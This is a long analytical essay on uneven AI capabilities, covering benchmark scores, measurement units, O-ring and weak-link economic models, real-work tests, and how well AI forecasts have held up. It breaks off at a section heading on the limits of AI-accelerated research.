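Recent ARC-AGI-2 results fit the index, but they are limited evidence for it. The average person in its data scores 60% on that test, far below the 95.8% GPT-6.2 Astra scored in November. A panel of people scores almost 100%, but only because a panel gets credit when some of its members succeed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task in the human study. On the older ARC-AGI-1, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5%, about the same as science and engineering graduates, who score 98%. The puzzles are now too easy to show whether the best models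 are near experts or well beyond them.

The researchers also used the index to test whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Their main version allows this by adding the four abilities together. When they instead required a test-taker to have every ability that a benchmark needs, the calculation did not converge, and a compromise between the two versions made worse predictions. These results slightly favour compensation, at least on existing benchmarks. But few of those benchmarks require a model to remember anything from one week to the next, which is where compensation is most likely to fail.

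### The problem of units

All these methods produce numbers, but the difference between two scores is a meaningful measure of progress only if every point is an equal step. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) relies on this assumption when it presents GPT-5's 57% as a sign that AI is already halfway to AGI.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. But if one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the scores do little more than rank them. They don't show that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics.

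More elaborate scales have the same defect. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve on which a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Those distances depend on the choice of curve, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores about as well. The index also correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so most of the information in it is their order.

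This matters for the claim that capacities advance at different rates, because a rate needs a unit. Suppose a model's reasoning score rises from 50% to 73% while its vision score rises from 88% to 95%. There are at least three reasonable ways to compare the two:

- In percentage points, reasoning advanced about three times as fast, by 23 points against 7.
- On the index's S-shaped curve, each gained about one unit, so they advanced equally.
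- In errors, vision advanced faster. Its error rate fell from 12% to 5%, a fall of 58%, while the error rate for reasoning fell from 50% to 27%, a fall of 46%.

Further testing of the model cannot settle which comparison is right. Lewis calls this a "counsel of despair", and the despair seems justified for precise claims about speed. The same problem affects the distances in the jaggedness index, since a standard deviation among people need not be the same amount of ability in mathematics as in vision.

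A weaker claim, about which capacity reached the human standard first, still holds because order does not depend on units. By 2025, GPT-5 had met all of Hendrycks and colleagues' standards for mathematics and none of those for long-term memory storage. Rescaling either measure would not change that order. This shows that the two capacities did not advance together, though it doesn't show the size of the gap, and how strong the evidence is depends on how comparable the standards are. Scoring each capacity by the percentage of people a model outperforms, as Google DeepMind proposes, would make the comparison fairer, provided that people and models had taken the same tests.

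## How much paid work can an AI with uneven abilities do?

A profile of separate scores doesn't show how much paid work a system can do. Employers pay for finished work, which usually needs several capacities at once, and a weakness in one can spoil what the others produce. Suppose a job has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, the share of jobs it completes properly is

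0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If its success rate at just one step falls to 20%, the share drops to 0.95⁹ × 0.2, or 13%.

The average success rate across the ten steps would still be 87.5%. A system that got every step right 87.5% of the time would complete 26% of jobs, twice as many as the uneven one. Two systems with the same average ability can therefore differ greatly in how much work they can finish alone, and the uneven one does worse.

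### When one bad step spoils the rest

Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer set out the idea in 1993. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who leaves out part of the recipe and a drummer who usually keeps time. Plenty of other work tolerates mistakes better. A typing error in a report rarely does much harm, and in many offices a colleague checks each stage before the next begins. The multiplication has the largest effect when nobody checks the work until the end.

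Many estimates of AI's effect on employment treat a job as a sum of tasks. Researchers judge which tasks AI could do or speed up, then average those judgments into an "exposure" score for the occupation. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that when tasks depend on one another, these scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. In their model, a job's output is the product of how well each task is done, and a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

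Suppose a job has three tasks, and the worker's quality on each task equals the share of the working day spent on it. Perfect work would earn $1,000. The firm can buy machines for $300 each, and each machine does one task at 90% quality.

| Machines | Quality of the finished work | Revenue | Left after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037 | $37 | $37 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.225 | $225 | −$75 |
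| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | $810 | $210 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | $729 | −$171 |

All three main results of Gans and Goldfarb's model appear in this table. One is that the value of automating a task depends on whether the other tasks are automated. The first machine adds $188 of revenue and the second adds $585, so a firm that considered each task separately would buy neither.

Firms may adopt automation in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly. In one example, a firm would do best with no machines if their quality were 79%, but with two if it were 80%.

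The third result is that workers' income can rise when machines do part of the job. A worker who keeps whatever is left after the firm has paid for the machines earns $37 without them and $210 with two. The worker can give the remaining task full attention, and the quality of that task now multiplies two good results instead of two poor ones. The higher income depends on the worker being hard to replace. If a machine that did the last task perfectly were available for $100, the firm would have little reason to pay a person $210.

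Radiologists are an example of partial automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016 and that they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI may take over everything they do.

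Higher pay doesn't guarantee more jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy, and cheaper, better advice might attract more clients. If demand doesn't grow, firms will need fewer lawyers. Gans also describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effects of automation depend on which tasks it removes. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the most expert part of a job, more people qualify for what is left, so wages may fall while employment rises.

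An exposure score of 90% is compatible with any of these outcomes. Predicting the effect on a job also requires knowing whether the other 10% limits the rest, and how much more of the service people would buy if it became cheaper.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to an entire economy. They call a task a weak link if it limits total output because the other tasks can't make up for it. Total output Y depends on the amount yᵢ of each task that people and machines carry out:

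Y = (Σ αᵢ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number αᵢ reflects the importance of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks can't replace each other, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks contributes to the sum in proportion to its cost. The sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and undoing the exponent gives

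new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the output multiple is 1/(1 − s), so making 80% of the economy free multiplies output by five. Five is a ceiling only if σ is 0.5 or less. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

| What becomes free | Share of output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
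| Most tasks | 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |

At σ = 1 every figure in the table would be infinite. The main lesson, that being superhuman at some tasks adds little while others lag, holds only if σ is well below 1. In a January talk, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, which implies that free cognitive work would raise output by 50%. By March they had settled on 0.3, which lowers the gain to less than 20%.

There is some evidence that σ is low. Economists who estimate how easily machines in general replace workers often get about 0.4 to 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower, because the usual estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Jones also observes that we have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to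 decide what to calculate. But σ describes how people have organised work so far. If tutoring by AI became free, schools might find ways to teach well with fewer teachers, and tasks that used to be complements would become partial substitutes.

The simple formula also leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged, as if the people AI replaced did nothing. Some would move to work that still needs people. If all of them moved and were just as productive there, the multiple for cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would rise from 1.19 to about 1.8. That is too optimistic, since few accountants could quickly become electricians, but it shows that the multiple depends heavily on whether people can make such moves.

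#### When machines can do the last tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's fuller model, workers can move between tasks and automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas. The long-run results depend on the last few per cent of tasks. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that seems likely to need people for decades include helping someone with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If machines can eventually do everything, including research, human work no longer limits output, and growth explodes.

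In the version of the model based on the record of American business, these two futures look almost identical for the next 75 years. So slow growth in the coming decades wouldn't show that some tasks will always need people. Growth is much faster in a version where machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps' forecasts largely to how seriously they take weak links. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives another reason. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it forecasts earlier automation. Someone who accepts the whole argument about weak links can still expect rapid growth if they think AI will soon be able to do the tasks holding the economy back.

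### When a good average disappoints

A company that buys an AI system usually knows its benchmark scores but not how it will do on the company's own work. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a system disappoints exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. The gap between the error rate in use and the error rate on the benchmark is

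Σ (share of the firm's work − share of the benchmark) × error rate

added up over the kinds of task. Suppose a system gets 2% of emails, 10% of summaries and 40% of spreadsheets wrong, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its error rate on the benchmark is 17%. At a firm whose work is 70% spreadsheets, 20% summaries and 10% emails, it will be 30%. At a firm that has 70% emails and 10% spreadsheets, it will be only 7%.

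The most useful improvement also differs between the two firms. Halving the errors on spreadsheets would remove 14 percentage points of error at the first firm and 2 at the other. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish scores for each kind of task, so that buyers can apply their own weights. This is a practical argument for reporting separate scores rather than a total. It holds even if the scores of different models correlate strongly, because a correlation helps a buyer choose between models but can't be used to predict how often the chosen model will fail.

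Users may also not know which tasks are the risky ones. A related paper, Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), compares AI to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres long, with longer spans being more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

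Similarly, if users' questions are spread evenly across the subject matter, more of them will fall in the large gaps in a model's knowledge than in the small ones. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer, but people still walk 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A model can therefore improve and make fewer mistakes while remaining just as uneven.

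A tool that would be too risky to use blindly becomes valuable if people can tell where it is reliable, because they can use it for those tasks and avoid the others. Gans cites a 2023 experiment with management consultants in which AI greatly improved their performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. The consultants evidently couldn't always tell where the AI was unreliable. Experience helps, but Gans's model implies that people are slow to learn where an AI is reliable if its reliability varies in many ways at once.

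### Two tests made from real work

Most benchmarks test abilities in isolation. Two recent ones use work that people were paid to do, and their results differ in a way that fits the O-ring model.

OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as producing a slide deck or a spreadsheet from a set of files (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's result with a person's, without being told which was which. In autumn 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons.

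That number describes models from more than a year ago, and it has limits even for them. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and the AI's writing style may sometimes have let them identify its work. Each task also came with full instructions, whereas in most jobs finding out what needs doing is part of the work. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. The test leaves out work that involves talking to colleagues or relies on knowledge nobody has written down.

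*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete freelance projects. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers and collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. They agree with each other more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which the AI's version is judged acceptable.

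In October 2025 no AI agent passed more than 2.5% of the projects, although a model could already match experts on nearly half of GDPval's tasks. The projects cover different kinds of work from those tasks, but their length probably contributes to the gap too. Suppose a project has five parts and every part must be acceptable. An AI with an independent 48% chance of getting each part right would complete 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, of such projects.

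The rate has since risen steeply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In the five-part example, the success rate on each part would have to rise from 48% to 84% to match this. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the sixteenfold rise in completed projects. Steady progress on the parts of a job can therefore leave the whole job out of reach for a long time, then bring much of it within reach in a year.

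GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and very advanced mathematics, but it passed only about 21% of the projects in Anthropic's comparison. Zhu found that economic and ordinary benchmarks rank models in much the same order. However, a model's score on one type of benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

A rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work. The rate counts every project equally, but a few expensive projects account for much of the money. The median project cost $200 and the average $633. If all the successes were in the cheaper half, they would make up at most 13% of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, projects that require contact with people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork,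 the freelance platform they used.

Neither test shows whether AI can hold down a job, because an employee is also expected to remember what went wrong months earlier. Both tests provide everything the system needs at the start and end when it hands over its files. A system could therefore do very well on both without long-term memory storage, the capacity on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile.

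### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it a series of unusual projects. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks the model almost meets that standard and calls it "Jagged AGI". The definition leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them.

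One project was to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. He thinks the project would have taken people months.

The weaknesses were in taste and judgement. The first version was accurate and dull. After Mollick complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings without considering Auden's own. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Under Google DeepMind's list of faculties, this looks more like a failure of metacognition than of knowledge or skill, although Mollick wonders whether he failed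 to explain what he wanted.

Mollick also asked the model to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before the launch because he doubted the model could run the business and worried it would take customers' money without giving them something worthwhile. He suspects a few hours of human work a week would make up for what the model can't do.

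These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose, with no human competitor for comparison. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post, found them convincing but couldn't afford to try the model on the same projects. The impressions are most useful for showing how the model's weaknesses have changed. Mollick says the unevenness no longer comes from simple errors or invented facts. The remaining problems are deciding what is worth doing and noticing when something has gone wrong. A test with a clear brief and a fixed standard will tend to miss both.

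### Working around a weakness

A business can make money from an AI that has a serious weakness if someone or something else does the work it is bad at. In the ten-step job, the uneven system succeeds at one step only 20% of the time. If a person takes over that step and does it with 95% reliability, the share of jobs done properly rises from 13% to 60%. The same help raises the share for the even system, which succeeds at every step 87.5% of the time, only from 26% to 29%. The uneven system does worse alone but much better with help, because its weakness is confined to one step that a person can take over.

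Help can be worthwhile even when nobody knows in advance which attempts will fail. Patwardhan and colleagues considered experts who let an AI try a task first and do it themselves if the result isn't good enough. If checking takes one hour and the task takes seven, the expert's average time is

1 + (1 − p) × 7 hours

where p is the AI's chance of success. At 50% this comes to 4.5 hours, a saving of more than a third. The AI only has to succeed more than one time in seven for the expert to come out ahead. But the saving disappears if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or if the expert misses mistakes that a client later finds.

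Better instructions and software can also compensate for a weakness. Many of GPT-5's losses on GDPval came from formatting errors that it was able to spot but usually didn't check for. The researchers told it to check its work by converting its files to images and inspecting them. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and serious formatting errors in its slides fell from 86% to 64%. These and other changes to the prompt raised its success rate by five percentage points.

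When AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, companies can redesign jobs around the tasks that remain. In Gans's example, a hospital where AI starts to read the scans might give radiologists a broader job that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the AI, or split these duties between two specialists. Studies that assume tasks will stay divided among jobs as they are now will miss such changes.

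Mollick (2026) goes further in *The Overhang*, arguing that people barely use the abilities AI already has. He thinks the models of September 2026 could transform large parts of the economy and, with proper guidance, reliably do weeks of human work. In one example, a model reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues. It marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown, and drew fog over the bookcases that the cameras hadn't reached. The user could therefore see which parts of the reconstruction were well supported, or in Gans's terms, where the supports of the bridge were.

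The argument makes a convincing case that AI doesn't have to be general to be valuable. But Mollick also says he could direct these projects because he knew enough about Eco and the other subjects to spot the AI's mistakes. Someone without that knowledge might accept a mistake the AI states confidently, so workarounds help experts more than beginners.

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, productivity statistics should show it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its growth range over the previous two years. That rules out a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but not large gains in particular occupations. In the weak-link model, even free and unlimited software would raise total output only once, by about 1% or 2%. Spread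 over several years, that gain would be hard to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs. The figure also can't show whether AI is unable to do more or companies have yet to reorganise around it, which took decades with electricity.

An uneven AI needs human help to be useful, and the hours this takes limit how much of the AI one person can use. Someone working full time could run ten newsletter businesses like Mollick's if each needed four hours of attention a week, or about 500 if each needed only the 20 minutes a month he asked for.

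## What do separable capacities imply for forecasts?

How soon AI can do without that help depends on whether its remaining weaknesses disappear together or one by one. Suppose AGI requires ten capacities, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the human standard by a certain year. If one underlying ability drives all ten, they arrive together, and the chance of AGI by that year is 90%. If they arrive independently, it is

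0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

Two people can therefore agree about every single capacity and still give 90% and 35% for AGI.

Acquiring all the missing capacities can take years longer than acquiring a particular one. Suppose each has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. A single capacity then has an even chance of arriving within about three years. Ten independent capacities have an even chance of all arriving within about twelve years, because the wait lasts until the last one arrives.

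Real capacities probably fall between these extremes, since money and computing power affect all of them. Imagine an even chance that the whole field moves fast, which gives each capacity a 99% chance of arriving in time, or slowly, which gives each 81%. Each capacity still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is

(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) / 2 = 0.51

As the example of engines and brakes showed, correlations between benchmark scores can't tell us how closely the arrival dates are linked.

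### Useful work before AGI

Most jobs don't need every capacity, so AI can do some of them long before it has all ten. The table is based on the assumptions that jobs are spread evenly over the possible combinations of capacities, and that AI can do a job only if it has every capacity the job needs.

| Capacities AI has | Jobs that need one | Jobs that need three | Jobs that need six |
|---|---|---|---|
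| 5 of 10 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 29% | 3% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AI with nine of the ten capacities could do 70% of the jobs that need three, although it would not count as AGI on a definition that requires all ten. If all ten capacities arrived together, AI would suddenly go from doing almost none of these jobs to doing all of them.

Real jobs are not spread so evenly. If the missing capacity were long-term memory, which most employees use every day, AI could do far fewer jobs than the table suggests. A missing sense of hearing would matter much less.

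### Extending a trend

One way to forecast AI is to find a measure that has risen steadily and extend the trend. The best-known example is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

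If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

horizon now × 2^(t/d)

Small differences in doubling time change the forecast a great deal. At the start of 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Doubling every seven months would bring it to 16 hours in a year, and doubling every four months to 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes choosing a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks to measure such a model precisely.

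Forecasters who extrapolate trends don't need to know what the parts of intelligence are. A long task draws on many abilities at once, so when models become able to complete longer tasks, developers are overcoming whatever limits the models, even if nobody has identified it. When METR introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, agents seemed to fail more from trouble linking many steps together than from lacking the skill for any one step. A forecaster working from a list of skills might have missed that weakness.

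The speed of the trend also seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less reliable, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

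Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw a model progress quickly through the easier range could mistake this for a lasting acceleration.

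The typical mistake in trend forecasting is to assume that a trend extends to capacities the tests do not require. METR's tasks were mostly software problems with checkable answers. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters could not have predicted either result from a trend line based on coding.

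#### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the trend badly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with success rates that OpenAI and Google had published for their own staff's use of AI. For the best models at the start of September 2026, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI, so the estimate must be about 12 minutes. When Naam compared figures for the same models, the gap fell to 33-fold.

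The choice of an 80% success threshold explains part of this gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour. The 80% horizon is so short because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer but vary widely between kinds of task. If agents failed at least a quarter of tasks at every length, they would have no 80% horizon.

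So Naam's figure is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can manage when the work suits it. But it is good evidence that a single number for task length doesn't capture how unevenly agents perform across kinds of work, and that companies need more than a benchmark trend to predict when they can leave an agent unsupervised.

### Listing what is missing

Other forecasters list the capacities that AI lacks and estimate how hard each will be to develop. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott did this for the domains in which GPT-5 lost points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. They sorted the necessary advances into three sizes: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, and an advance as large as the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

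They thought ordinary engineering would be enough for six of the seven weak domains. In visual reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial test in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against 88.9% for people. GPT-5 invented more than 30% of its answers to a set of obscure factual questions, but Anthropic's models invented far fewer, so the problem looked solvable. Only long-term memory storage, or continual learning, seemed to need a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

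Such an estimate depends on how closely the gaps are linked. Suppose each of the six ordinary gaps has a 95% chance of closing by the end of 2028. If they close independently, the chance that all six close by then is 74%, and the breakthrough in memory must be 68% likely for the overall chance to reach 50%. If the six either all close or all stay open, the breakthrough need only be 53% likely. Khoja and Hiscott do not say how closely they think the gaps are linked.

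Unlike a trend, a list of capacities draws attention to those the usual tests leave out. For example, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives 2032 as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Meeting that standard requires lasting memory and efficiency with data, since a new employee learns from a handful of examples. Higher scores on coding tests are little help in predicting when AI will have either.

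Forecasters who list missing capacities tend to go wrong by treating every gap as a separate problem. One advance may close several gaps, as reasoning at length did for mathematics, programming and grid puzzles. Forecasters can also easily mistake not knowing how to solve a problem for evidence that the solution is far away. A list can also make a forecast too optimistic if it omits a capacity, because the estimate then leaves out the time needed to develop it.

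### How the forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

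| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

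Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but still hadn't expected a score of 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent burst of progress would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. On the S-shaped curves that describe benchmark scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay very low for years and then rise quickly.

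The errors ran in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

The pattern of errors fits the view that capacities are separable. Forecasters' errors were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and much smaller on how widely people use AI at work. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now. Someone who thought of general intelligence as a single rising quantity, and who correctly predicted the progress in mathematics, would probably have overestimated the effect on the economy.

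### Three capacities that AI was said to lack

#### Original mathematics

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a far more optimistic forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

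#### Visual reasoning

Khoja and Hiscott noted in October 2025 that models did worse than most people at pattern puzzles shown as pictures. They suspected that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them, because describing the same puzzles in words raised the best models' scores by 15 to 40 points. They expected ordinary engineering to fix this. Thirteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 90.2% on Kelly and colleagues' vision questions under the strict rule, so vision had lagged behind, but only for a short time.

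#### Lasting memory

The same article described models as having a kind of amnesia, because they start afresh with each session. Developers have since improved the substitutes for lasting memory, but models still do not normally learn from experience after training. Over the same period, their mathematical work has advanced from school competition problems to famous open problems.

The sceptics were badly wrong about speed in the first case, and also wrong about separability, because solving set problems and finding new proofs were much more closely linked than they had supposed. In vision, those who called the capacity separate were right, but the gap closed so quickly that the distinction would hardly have changed a ten-year plan. Memory is the sceptics' strongest example. If it stays unsolved for several more years, those who treated it as a separate problem will have made the better forecast,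 even if they were too pessimistic about everything else.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All the calculations so far leave out AI's own contribution to AI research. If AI does this research, strength in one capacity can speed up progress in others. For example, a model that is good at programming but has no lasting memory can run more experiments on memory. The capacities would still be separate and have different solutions, but when one arrived would affect when the others did.

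In the earlier example, ten independent capacities had an even chance of all arriving within about twelve years. If AI doubled the speed of work on every one of them, that time would fall to about six years. If it doubled the speed for only eight, because nobody could check progress on the other two automatically, the time would be about seven and a half years. Even if AI solved those eight immediately, the other two would still need about five and a half years to have an even chance of both arriving. These two would limit the pace of research, much as a task that needs a person can limit production.

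#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the size of this effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

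Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

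METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

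Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The index also lacks equal units, so "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale. Because the index covers well-specified tasks, we can't infer from a faster rise whether research on lasting memory or judgement has sped up.

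#### What limits the effect

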